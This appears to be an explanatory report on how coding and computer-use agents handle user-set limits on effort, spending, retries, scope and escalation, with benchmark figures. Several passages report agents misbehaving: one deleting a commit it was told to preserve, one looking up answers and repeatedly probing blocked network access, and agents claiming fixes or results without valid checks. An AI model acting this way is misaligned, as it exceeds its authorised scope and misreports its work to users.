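# User-set limits on effort, retries, scope and escalation in coding and computer-use agents

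## Agents, and the four kinds of limit a user can set

A coding agent or computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a whole task, such as repairing a program or fetching a document from a website, where a chatbot would give a single answer. Users usually attach conditions about how hard the agent tries, how much money it spends, how often it retries after failing, which files and accounts it touches, and when it comes back to ask. A few of these conditions are software settings, and users type the rest in ordinary language. Whether agents keep to them depends partly on the software around the model and partly on how developers train the model. The two are easy to confuse because a run that ends at five dollars looks the same on the bill whether the agent stopped on its own or a program cut it off.

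### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is roughly a short word or part of a longer one. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's family of models, handles a request. Software splits the user's text into tokens and replaces each with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. The model then computes which token probably comes next, adds it to the sequence and runs the whole computation again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes. Tokens are also the unit of billing. The model's reasoning, its requests to use tools and its messages to the user all cost the same per token, so when an agent does more work, it nearly always costs more money.

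A model alone can only produce text. It becomes an agent when it can call tools through surrounding software called the harness. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as "run this command" or "open this file", and the harness carries it out and returns the result as text. The harness also keeps the history of the run. The cycle of model output, tool call and tool result is the agentic loop, and each pass through it is a turn. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call or the harness stops it.

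Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces a short coding run that begins with the prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a file of login code. On the first turn, the model calls a tool to run the tests, and the harness runs them and returns three failures. On the second, it reads the code and the test file. On the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which all pass. On the fourth, it tells the user in plain text that the bug is fixed, and the run ends because that turn contains no tool call. The sample output for a similar job shows a cost of about three cents. The model alone determined that this job needed three rounds of tool use. The harness has no limit on turns or spending unless the user sets one.

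A computer-use agent runs the same loop with a screen instead of a command line. Suppose a user asks it to save October's phone bill in a folder called Invoices. The harness sends the model a screenshot of the phone company's website, the model replies with a point on the screen to click, and the harness clicks there and sends a new screenshot. On the second turn, a banner covers the page, offering to move the account to paperless billing, with a large "Accept" and a small "Not now". The agent clicks one of them, downloads the bill and reports back. If it clicked "Accept", it also switched the account to paperless billing, which the user hadn't asked for. A harness can check an edited file's path against a list of permitted folders, but it has much less information for judging whether a click at a pair of coordinates is within scope.

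### The four kinds of limit

A single order can carry all of them:

> Fix the failing login test. Make at most three attempts, spend at most $5, change nothing outside src/auth, and ask me if you are blocked.

(Here src/auth is the folder that holds the login code.)

The five dollars is a limit on effort and spending. This kind of limit caps how much work the agent does. A user can state it in money, tokens, minutes or turns, or more loosely by asking for a quick or thorough job.

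The three attempts are a retry limit, which caps how many times the agent may try to reach the same goal. This is separate from the spending limit, because an agent can make forty attempts for a dollar, each leaving a few more stray changes in the code, or spend the whole five dollars on one.

Scope is the set of files, systems, accounts and kinds of action that the user has authorised for the task. A single edit in the wrong folder exceeds it, however little work the agent has done, because scope isn't a quantity that gets used up.

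Escalation means stopping to hand a decision back to the user, or to another person, before going on. An escalation rule requires the agent to take an action, so the agent can break it simply by continuing its work.

The four limits affect one another. An agent with a narrow scope runs out of permitted options sooner, so the rule about when to ask the user applies more often. According to Anthropic, Claude also tends to ask the user for more context at lower effort, whereas at higher effort it would spend tokens finding out for itself. A user who lowers effort to save money may therefore get more questions.

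### Three ways of expressing a limit

The first way is a setting that developers trained the model to respond to. An effort level such as "low" or "high" is sent with the prompt, and the model has learned in training how to behave at each level, including how many files to read, how much to check and how long to continue before reporting. The setting influences how much work the model does but doesn't fix an amount.

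A written instruction is the most flexible way to set a limit. The user can type "make at most three attempts" into the prompt, or put a standing rule in a project file that the harness includes with every request. An instruction can use concepts that no product has a setting for, such as "blocked". The model receives the instruction as part of its input text, and nothing outside the model enforces it unless someone has also built a check.

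An enforced cap is a limit that software outside the model applies by refusing or cutting off further work. It doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but it can only act on things the harness can count or match, such as turns, dollars, tool names and commands. In Anthropic's harness, reaching the maximum number of turns ends the run, while a forbidden tool call lets it continue. The model gets a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A limit on scope can therefore leave the agent to decide whether to retry or escalate.

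With Anthropic's controls, the login order sorts out roughly as follows.

| Limit | Trained setting | Written instruction | Enforced cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and spending | Effort level; task budget (a token allowance shown to the model) | "Spend at most $5" | Maximum dollars; maximum turns |
| Retries | Effort level, indirectly | "Make at most three attempts" | Maximum turns, as a rough stand-in |
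| Scope | No dedicated setting | "Change nothing outside src/auth" | Blocked tools; checks on a tool call before it runs |
| Escalation | Effort level, indirectly | "Ask me if you are blocked" | Compulsory approval before a tool runs |

Only the written column captures all four clauses as the user meant them. In the last column, for example, a cap of ten turns probably doesn't limit the number of attempts, because three attempts at a login bug might take six turns or sixty.

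### Adherence, overrun and early abort

An agent adheres to a limit when it keeps within the limit by its own conduct. Being stopped by an enforced cap is different, even if the totals are the same. For example, if the four-turn run above were capped at two turns of tool use, the harness would stop it after the model had read the files but before it had edited anything, and would return an error code with no final answer. The run would stay within two turns only because the harness stopped it.

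The same goes for money. Suppose two runs both end at about $5, the user's limit. In one, the agent stops editing as it nears the limit, leaves the code working and writes down what it has ruled out. In the other, the harness cuts the agent off halfway through changing a function, leaving the user with a broken file and no explanation. Only the first agent adhered to the limit. A run that never comes near its limits provides very little evidence of adherence. If an agent fixes the login test on its first attempt for three cents, it has stayed within limits of three attempts and $5, but neither limit constrained it.

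An agent can fail its user by overrunning a limit or by aborting early. An overrun is using or doing more than the limit allows. An early abort is giving up on a task that the agent could have finished within the limit. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes versions of both for its token allowance, which is advisory rather than enforced. Claude may exceed the allowance when interrupting a step would be more disruptive than finishing it. When the allowance is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding task of several hours, Claude may decline the task, drastically reduce its scope, or stop with a partial result. Stopping is reasonable if the task would not fit within the allowance, but it is an early abort if the agent misjudged and could have finished.

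Both failures have counterparts for the other limits. An agent overruns its scope by editing a neighbouring file outside it, and aborts early if it takes "change nothing" to mean "read nothing" and gives up for lack of information. With escalation, it overruns by continuing past a decision that belonged to the user, and aborts early by handing the job back over a question it could have answered by reading the next file. Adherence alone is therefore a poor measure of an agent, since one that refuses every job breaks no limits.

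### What the login order leaves open

The order is clearer than much of what people type, and a careful colleague would still have questions about every clause.

- "Fix the failing login test." The user may want the test to pass or the login to work, and an agent can get a pass by weakening the test. The sentence is silent on other tests that the repair might break, and on a test that passes on one run and fails on the next.
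- "Make at most three attempts." An attempt could be one edit, one edit plus a test run, or one theory of the bug pursued through a dozen edits. It is unclear whether the first test run counts, made only to see the failure, or a command that failed because of a typing error. If the agent starts helper agents, their attempts may or may not belong to the same three. The clause also gives no instruction about the leftover edits after a third failure.
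- "Spend at most $5." This might cover only the model's tokens, or also the rented machines that run the tests. It might be a ceiling, or a hint about how much the job is worth. The user has not indicated whether $5.10 is acceptable if the alternative is a half-finished edit, or whether the agent should hold something back to pay for its closing report. Nor is it certain that the agent can see its own bill.
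- "Change nothing outside src/auth." Running a test often writes logs and temporary files elsewhere. Installing a missing package alters files at the top of the project. The login test may itself live in another folder, and it may write to a shared database, which is not in any folder. A change that the agent makes and then undoes is another doubtful case.
- "Ask me if you are blocked." An agent might count itself blocked when it lacks a password, when two attempts have failed, or when it merely suspects that the fault lies out of bounds. The user has not said how long to wait for a reply, what to do in the meantime, or whether an answer starts the three attempts afresh.

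The clauses can also conflict. Suppose the agent finds on its first attempt that the real bug is in src/session. The wording supports three responses. The agent could patch around the bug from inside src/auth, which stays within the folder limit but leaves the cause in place. It could ask the user immediately, with two attempts and most of the money unused. Or it could use up its attempts first, on the view that it isn't blocked while it still has something permitted to try.

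### Why longer runs matter

In a four-turn run the user can read every step, and a misreading of "attempt" costs pennies, but such short runs are becoming less typical. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, tracks the change using the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced. It is the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's running table of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, added in August 2025. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that models were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Their update added tasks that take people far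 longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), and growth was still exponential on work with checkable answers.

These numbers measure how hard a task is, in skilled-human time. METR warns against reading them, as people often do, as the length of time an agent can run alone, and notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The exact values are also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With such an error, a measured horizon of 16 hours could really be about 7 or about 37.

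The word "half" in the definition matters as much as the hours, because limits bind mainly in runs that go badly, and at the horizon about half of them do. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Another attempt may well succeed on a mixed task but only wastes money on a hopeless one. An agent in the middle of a failing run has to judge which kind it is facing, and the evidence that models are improving at judgement is weaker. METR also had models design new evaluations for its researchers to score. According to Newsroom America's account of the November update, the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although some newer models now come out "borderline above the bar".

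A long run can also make an agent lose the limits themselves. A model can take in only so much text at once, and when a run's history approaches that maximum, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive compaction, and users usually state their limits in the first message.

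## Effort levels and what they change

A limit typed into the first message can disappear when the harness compacts the history. An effort level is more durable because the software sends it with every request. According to Anthropic, the level sets how thorough and certain Claude must be before it treats a task as done. It affects only how much work the model does, not what the model knows.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one way to train a model to respond to the effort level. The developers penalized reasoning tokens more heavily at lower effort but set no hard token budget at any level. A model trained this way tends to be brief at low effort, but it doesn't have to stop at a particular number of tokens.

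### Anthropic's five levels

Anthropic's *Effort*, the reference page for the setting, describes five levels.

| Level | Intended behaviour | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| low | Large token savings, some loss of capability | Simple tasks, helper agents |
| medium | Moderate token savings | Agent work that balances speed, cost and quality |
| high | As many tokens as an excellent result needs | Hard coding problems, complex reasoning |
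| xhigh | More capability for long work | Runs of over 30 minutes that use millions of tokens |
| max | No constraint on token spending | The deepest reasoning and most thorough analysis |

The effort level affects everything the model writes, including its requests to use tools. At low effort, Claude may skip thinking on a simple problem. It makes fewer tool calls, combines several operations into one call and starts work without announcing a plan. At higher effort, it thinks longer, makes more calls and tends to explain its plan first. On the login job from the previous section, a low-effort agent might read the test and one source file, make an edit and report back. A high-effort agent might also read the session code, run the whole test suite and redo its first fix before replying.

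On recent models, the effort setting hardly changes the length of the visible answer. Anthropic advises users of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2 to ask for shorter replies in the prompt, because lowering effort won't reliably produce them. A short closing message is therefore a poor guide to how much effort the agent spent.

The effort level can change during a run. On newer Claude models, a developer can insert a message that sets the level for later turns, a feature called per-message effort. This preserves the prompt cache, which is the provider's stored processing of the conversation so far. Sending a new level with the next request instead can invalidate the cache, which is expensive in a long run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page for one of its strongest models, lists fresh input at ten times the price of cached input. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the GPT-6 models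 have an equivalent feature that also preserves the cache. A harness could use either feature to make routine edits at low effort and raise the level for the final checks.

### OpenAI's and Google's versions

OpenAI's setting, reasoning.effort, has seven possible values (none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max), but individual models support only some of them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, accepts low through max and returns an error for "none". OpenAI describes the setting as guidance on how much to think, which is narrower than Anthropic's description, but the setting also seems to affect what the agent does. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests higher effort to help the model persist through the final checks on long tasks. The GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a separate "pro" mode that does more work at the chosen effort level. OpenAI bills for the extra work, so spending doesn't depend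 on the level alone.

Google's thinking levels are minimal, low, medium and high, with differences between models. *Gemini thinking* lists three of them for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with medium as the default. Google introduced the setting in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, which calls the levels relative guidelines and does not guarantee any number of tokens.

Many people reach these models through software that translates one company's effort scale into another's, which can change the level they chose. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the manual for a programming library, high, xhigh and max all become the same level on Gemini. Vercel's gateway to many providers' models keeps low as low on Gemini 3 models but changes every other level to high. Someone who picks medium there to save money gets high unless they use Google's own setting instead.

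### The older thinking budgets

Anthropic and Google let developers set a thinking budget in tokens before they moved to levels. Anthropic's parameter, budget_tokens, covered only the model's reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 accepts both a budget and an effort level. Anthropic deprecated the budget on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and removed it from Claude Sonnet 5, which returns an error for any request that includes one.

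Google had a similar parameter, thinking_budget, for its Gemini 2.5 models. Developers could set it as high as 32,768 tokens on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes this as a soft limit and says the actual total can vary. The levels that replaced it have no token number. Anthropic's task budget does, but it is advisory and covers the whole job.

### Why a level is not a limit

Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and notes that Claude still thinks at low effort when a problem is hard enough. "Low" doesn't specify an amount, so an agent can't exceed it the way it can exceed a $5 spending limit. People who need a hard limit have to set one separately, with a control such as max_tokens, which cuts off a response that reaches it. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared effort levels across eight models,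 and on one benchmark they also capped each run at $5. They left out the max effort level for the OpenAI and Anthropic models because it would have cost too much.

The same effort level also means different things on different models, so a user who upgrades the model without changing the setting has, in effect, given a different instruction. Medium effort on Claude Sonnet 5 is roughly comparable to high effort on Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Sonnet 5.5, so "medium" there doesn't produce the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5, and the company tells developers to test their settings again. It had made a similar change in April with Opus 4.7, as Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) mentions. Opus 4.7 also keeps to the lower levels more strictly than the model before it.

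Users who don't set an effort level get the default, which varies by model. Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a request with no effort setting drops a level when the developer switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's earlier models, gpt-5.1 defaulted to no reasoning and gpt-5-pro allowed only high, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*. Google's defaults run from minimal on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to high on the preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

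Some evidence suggests instead that an effort level works as a ceiling. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) measured the length of models' reasoning on arithmetic and logic questions. On arithmetic, high effort produced about as many tokens as low, and on the other tasks the differences were modest. The paper concludes that the setting acts mainly as an upper budget, while training determines how much the model actually thinks about each question. Sun and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion for coding agents, where effort behaved like a multiplier on computation. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement, since a model has little left to do once it has solved an arithmetic problem, whereas a coding agent can always read another file or run another test. For agents, the multiplier seems the better description. Even if there is a ceiling, nobody states it in tokens,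 so users can't check their bill against it.

### Whether spending rises with the level

On average, the effort level makes a large difference to what a task costs. Sun and colleagues ran their models on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on 44 repairs to real software from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. They kept the tasks, prompts and harness fixed and changed only the effort level. To avoid mixing up easy and hard tasks, they compared costs on the tasks that a model had solved at every level.

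On those SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the average cost for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh, partly because runs were longer. The average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and because each call processes the growing history again, input charges more than tripled. On Terminal-Bench, the cost rose 2.5 times for GPT-5.6-sol and 3 times for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures exclude the user's time. If the user waits for the agent and their time is worth $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, the $1.24 becomes $4.62.

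Anthropic says that Claude generally won't inflate its usage on simple tasks at higher effort. The company labels its charts of effort, tokens and quality as illustrations, and they contain no benchmark data. The measurements suggest that the claim is only partly right. An agent may well use fewer tokens on an easy task than on a hard one, but it still uses more on the easy task at high effort than at low effort, with the same result.

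Setting effort to "none" can cost more than setting it to "low". On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna, a smaller OpenAI model, solved at both settings, it averaged 21.5 calls at "none" and 5.4 at "low", and the runs at "none" cost 4.6 times as much. Without reasoning, the model used fewer tokens per step but needed many more steps.

Individual tasks are less orderly than the averages. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tried all five levels of Claude Opus 5 on two programming jobs, the core of a business-management system and the geometry engine of a drawing program. The agent got full marks every time, at these costs:

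| Level | Business system | Drawing engine |
|---|---|---|
| low | $1.00 | $6.95 |
| medium | $1.85 | $8.09 |
| high | $2.71 | $7.09 |
| xhigh | $4.37 | $13.36 |
| max | $4.79 | about $16 |

On the drawing engine, high effort cost less than medium because the agent finished in 46 turns instead of 64. Variation of that size is unsurprising. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites Bai and colleagues (2026), who found that token use on the same coding task could differ by a factor of up to 30 between runs, which is wider than the gap between the cheapest and most expensive levels in either column. Raising the level raises the expected cost, but the cost of the next run remains hard to predict.

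The saving from lowering effort also depends on the harness. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) applied the same rules for lowering Claude Sonnet 5's effort to five tasks in two harnesses. The saving was about 19% in Anthropic's Claude Code and about 75% in DeepSeek's harness, which turned on heavy reasoning by default. A cost-saving setting copied from a team with a different harness may therefore save much more or less than it did for that team.

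### What the extra spending buys

Scores usually improve as effort rises from low to high, but above high they no longer improve consistently. Weinberger and Hozez also ran two Claude models on 25 hard repair tasks, and *GameASG-Bench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 47 game-building tasks. The table shows the share of tasks solved, alongside three of the Terminal-Bench results.

| Model and tasks | low | medium | high | xhigh | max | Source |
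|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Terminal-Bench | 76% | 76% | 85% | 82% | – | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6-luna, Terminal-Bench | 49% | 53% | 63% | 71% | – | Sun and colleagues |
| Kimi K3, Terminal-Bench | 78% | – | 81% | – | 73% | Sun and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5, hard repairs | 68% | – | 72% | 64% | – | Weinberger and Hozez |
| Claude Sonnet 5, hard repairs | 48% | – | 76% | 68% | – | Weinberger and Hozez |
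| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, games | 15% | – | 40% | – | 38% | *GameASG-Bench* |

Most of the drops at the highest effort levels amount to a few tasks and could easily be noise. The lack of gains is harder to dismiss because higher effort costs more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 37% more reasoning tokens at max than at high and solved one task fewer. On the hard repairs, xhigh cost between 2.4 and 4.5 times as much as low. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found the same diminishing returns across several model families, and Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 has most of its capability at high. In the table, only GPT-5.6-luna kept improving up to xhigh. All of these are coding tasks, and a computer-use agent that works from screenshots may behave differently.

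Some of the measured gains from higher effort disappear when the model can't look up the answer. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks came with the software's full history, which could include the correct fix. GPT-5.6-sol looked up that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh, and its score rose from 61% to 77%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted the network, it scored 59% at both levels. Other models still gained from higher effort on the corrected tasks, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rose from 55% at low to 73% at max.

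A higher level can also fail where a lower one succeeded. When GPT-5.6-sol moved from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five tasks it had failed at high but failed eight it had solved. With one run per task, much of this is luck. A follow-up with four runs per task on another benchmark found reversals at about the rate expected by chance, but chance still affects a user who runs a task only once.

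Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest only if an outside check fails. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models solved more tasks this way than by always using the highest level, but costs fell for only four. Part of the gain probably comes from simply having a second attempt. A retry also uses the second of the user's three attempts, and the method needs a trustworthy check, which the login job has but many jobs lack. Letting the model choose its own level from the task description worked no more consistently than choosing at random.

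### When low effort skips the tests

Suppose the user sends the login order at low effort. The agent finds a plausible bug, edits one line and reports that the login is fixed, without running the test. Anthropic lists unread files and tests that Claude didn't run as signs that the effort level was too low. It also warns that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for high-volume work, is more likely to skip searches and checks and to stop early at low effort when the agent's prompt is long. Sun and colleagues found the same tendency when they counted checking steps in agents' records. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both ends of the effort scale, it averaged 6.6 such steps at the lower end and 12.3 at the upper end.

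If an agent set to low effort edits code without testing it, it's unclear whether the agent has done what the user wanted. The user chose low effort, running tests costs money, and Anthropic says openly that less effort means fewer checks. But the user asked for a fix, and the agent can't be sure that an untested edit works.

Whether a low-effort agent should skip a check probably depends on what the check is for. In the login order, the job is to make the failing test pass, so the agent has to rerun that test to know whether it has finished. Rerunning the other four hundred tests only adds confidence, so a low-effort agent can reasonably skip them. Many orders are less clear about which checks are necessary. A request to tidy up the login page, for example, names no test, so the agent's best option is to say in a sentence what it didn't check.

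In a small experiment, Weinberger and Hozez used a written instruction instead of an effort level, telling agents to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop. The instruction did no harm on clearly specified tasks. On an ambiguous task, agents with the instruction failed hidden tests in three out of five runs, compared with none out of five without it, because they never opened a requirements file in the project. An agent that is saving effort may skip a file it needs to read to learn that the task requires more effort.

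More checking doesn't guarantee success either. On one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol passed at low effort. At its highest effort, it reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the grader's check. In Weinberger and Hozez's data, the runs with the most redundant checking cost about 18 times as much as runs with none and succeeded no more often. One agent reran a passing test suite six times. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra tends to test small changes more broadly than necessary, and suggests stating in the prompt how much testing to do. For the login job, "run the login test after your last edit" specifies what the user wants far more precisely than any of the five effort levels.

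### Whether saving effort weakens other limits

For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic recommends starting at medium effort for most work but using high for strict instruction following. This matters for every other kind of limit, since "at most three attempts" and "change nothing outside src/auth" are instructions. A user who lowers the effort to save money may make the agent less reliable at following them. One possible reason is that keeping a limit takes work, such as counting attempts or checking where a file is before editing it, and a model that has learned to economise might skip some of that work. Anthropic gives no figures with the recommendation, so the size of the effect is unknown.

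High effort has its own risks. Anthropic's tutorial on the setting lists missed instructions as a sign of too little effort and work beyond the request as a sign of too much. At lower levels, Opus 4.7 is more likely to do only what the user asked. Sun and colleagues describe a task in which GLM-5.2, an open model, had to clean up a software repository. At maximum effort, it rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit (a saved version of the code) that the task required it to preserve. The lower-effort run kept the commit and passed. In the restricted version of SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol tried to look up answers online on 9% of tasks at low effort and 68% at xhigh, even though the network restrictions rejected the attempts. This shows that the model tried to get past a barrier much more often at higher effort, but it doesn't prove that the model would have ignored a written ban.

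Low effort seems more likely to make an agent break rules that require it to do something, such as running a test or rereading the order, while high effort seems more likely to make it break rules about what to leave alone. This is a guess from scattered evidence. A proper test would give agents the same limits at every effort level and count each kind of breach separately.

Following Anthropic's advice can bring the limits into conflict. Raising the effort from low to high made Opus 5's business-system job 2.7 times as expensive. At that ratio, a job that costs $2 at low effort would cost about $5.40 at high effort, so a user who raised the effort to help the agent keep to the other limits in the login order would exceed the $5 limit.

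## Advisory budgets and enforced caps

Effort levels don't specify an amount, so a user who wants the login job to cost at most $5 needs another control. An advisory budget gives the model an amount to aim for, which lets it plan its work and finish neatly, but the model may exceed it. An enforced cap holds even if the agent ignores it, but may stop the agent in the middle of its work.

### Anthropic's countdown

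Anthropic introduced an advisory budget for whole jobs, called a task budget, in April 2026 alongside Claude Opus 4.7. A developer sends a total with the request, such as 100,000 tokens. Anthropic's server then puts a running countdown into the conversation and updates it as Claude thinks, calls tools, reads results and writes. Claude uses the countdown to pace itself, and thinks less as the budget runs down. The API doesn't return the countdown to developers, so they have to add up the tokens themselves to know how much remains.

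The budget counts each token once, when Claude first generates or reads it. Anthropic's example is a security audit with a budget of 100,000 tokens.

| Turn | New material | Tokens counted | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking and a request to check the project's packages | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | A 2,800-token result, then 4,000 tokens of thinking and a search request | 6,800 | 88,200 |
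| 3 | A 1,200-token result, then a 6,000-token report | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The audit uses 19,000 tokens of its budget, but the provider bills for more than that because the harness resends the whole history on every turn. The difference is small in a three-turn run but grows quickly as turns are added. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, a 100-turn run uses 100,000 tokens of the budget, while the harness resends about 4.95 million tokens of earlier history. Even if the prompt cache cuts the price of that history to a tenth, it costs the same as 495,000 tokens of fresh input. A developer therefore can't convert $5 into a task budget without estimating how many turns the job will take.

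Each new message from the user starts a fresh budget. If the agent runs out and the user types "Continue", the agent gets the full allowance again, although the countdown currently subtracts any earlier history still in the conversation.

Compaction can also make the token count wrong. When Anthropic's server writes the summary, the tokens already used on the current job still count. When the developer's harness writes it, the server has no record of the earlier use and restarts from the full total unless the harness sends the remaining amount. If an agent has used 45,000 of 128,000 tokens, the harness should send 83,000. If it sends nothing, the agent can use 173,000 tokens in all before its countdown reaches zero. If the harness lowers the remaining amount but still resends the full history, the server subtracts the same tokens twice and Claude wraps up too early. The harness causes both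 errors, since the agent keeps to the number it received.

A budget that is far too small can make Claude decline a job, because Claude sees the countdown from the first turn and can compare it with the work required. Anthropic gives the example of a coding job of several hours with a budget of 20,000 tokens, the smallest the API accepts. It advises developers who get unexpected refusals to raise the budget before looking for other causes. It recommends choosing a budget by running a sample of tasks without one and starting at the 99th percentile of their token use, which only one task in a hundred exceeds. A budget that high limits unusually large runs but probably saves few tokens on ordinary ones.

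### Cutting off a response or a run

The simplest enforced cap is max_tokens, the limit on the length of a single response. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that this limit can cut a response off in the middle of a tool call. The harness can't run an incomplete tool call, so the developer has to send the request again with a higher limit and pay for a second response.

OpenAI's equivalent, max_output_tokens, covers both reasoning and the final answer, according to documentation quoted in the forum thread *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*. A model can therefore reach a low limit before it begins the answer. In another thread, *Responses API* (2026), a developer reported that some models had used tokens on reasoning and returned no message.

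A cap on each response does little to limit a long run. With max_tokens at 64,000, the minimum Anthropic recommends for its two highest effort levels, an agent that makes 50 requests could still generate 3.2 million tokens.

In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on its own servers, a session budget sets a spending cap for the whole run. The service adds up the token costs of the main agent and its helpers at public list prices. When the total reaches the cap, the service pauses the run and keeps the files, the conversation and the state of the tools. Avilla (2026) demonstrates this in *Budgets* with an agent that researches a market and writes a report. With a deliberately low cap of 10 cents, the agent made 11 tool calls and wrote nothing before the service paused it. It had spent 12 cents, because the service checks the total only between requests and lets the current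 one finish. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at $1.83.

Docker's software for running agents also has a budget for the whole run. Docker's *Budget* describes limits on money, tokens and working time, which the software checks between turns. Agents that share a budget count towards the same limits, so an agent can't multiply its allowance by starting more helpers. Compaction doesn't reset the totals, which include the model calls that write the summaries. However, a model without a known price adds nothing to the money total, and restarting the server resets the counters to zero. Unlike Anthropic's service, Docker's software doesn't offer to continue after a stop, so the user has to edit the configuration to raise the limit.

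An enforced cap can stop an agent without warning. *Task budgets countdown*, from the manual for the agent-coordinating program Bernstein, describes an agent that starts one more file just before the program kills it. Bernstein therefore adds a line to each message with the tokens, dollars and steps that remain. Combining a countdown with a cap is harder in Anthropic's own products. Task budgets aren't available in Managed Agents or Claude Code, so a session budget can pause an agent that has no official countdown to plan by.

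### Reserving the money before each request

Session budgets and Docker's limits can both overshoot by one step because they react to money that the agent has already spent. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) gives developers code that checks first. The controller repeats four steps for every request:

1. Count the input tokens.
2. Calculate the most the request could cost, using the highest price for input and the longest reply the settings allow.
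3. If that amount fits in the remaining budget, reserve it and send the request. If it doesn't fit, stop.
4. When the reply arrives, record the actual cost and release the rest of the reservation.

OpenAI's example, with invented prices, is a customer's question about when an order will arrive and a budget of $0.02. The request has 1,200 input tokens, and the reply can have at most 250. The highest price for input is $8 per million tokens, which applies when the provider stores it in the cache, and output costs $20 per million. The reservation is therefore:

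(1,200 × $8 + 250 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0146

This fits within the budget, so the controller sends the request. The reply has 200 tokens, and much of the input qualifies for lower prices, so the request actually costs $0.01. A second request could also cost up to $0.0146, more than the remaining $0.01, so the controller stops without sending it.

If the second reply had cost the same as the first, the run would have ended at exactly $0.02. The controller blocked work that would probably have fit within the budget, because it has to allow for the worst case. This is the drawback of never overshooting, and it matters most near the end of a budget or when each request is large compared with the total.

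If the connection fails after a request goes out, OpenAI may still charge for it, so the controller permanently blocks the run and keeps the money reserved. The budget covers only model tokens, so a user who wants to spend at most $5 in total needs another limit for charges such as web searches and storage.

A cap on a whole account is simpler to set up but slower to stop spending. OpenAI's project budgets used to send only alerts, as a developer complained in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*. OpenAI now also offers hard limits, which reject requests once monthly spending reaches the limit, but it warns that enforcement isn't instant and spending can go slightly over. One developer reported a much larger overrun in *$563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account*, and blamed a delay between the system that accepts requests and the one that handles billing.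 OpenAI hasn't confirmed the report in the thread, but a check before each request should prevent this kind of overrun.

### A catalogue of 63 overruns

For *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) studied how agents overspend in practice by searching the public fault reports of 21 open-source projects on GitHub. Each project had at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Khan searched for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 reports. Of these, 63 were confirmed overruns, 28 were cases in which the maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken control, 14 were requests for new controls, and five were unclear.

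Khan sorted all 110 reports, including those that weren't confirmed overruns, by cause.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that users couldn't see or track properly | 22 |
| Conversation histories that grew too large | 13 |
| Stored data that grew too large | 13 |
| A missing or broken budget control | 12 |
| Agents that delegated work to several others | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
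| Images and other media that used too many tokens | 6 |

A second person classified the reports independently. The two raters agreed well on the type of each report (kappa 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but only moderately on its cause (kappa 0.44). Many reports fit several causes. The counts are therefore a rough guide to what goes wrong.

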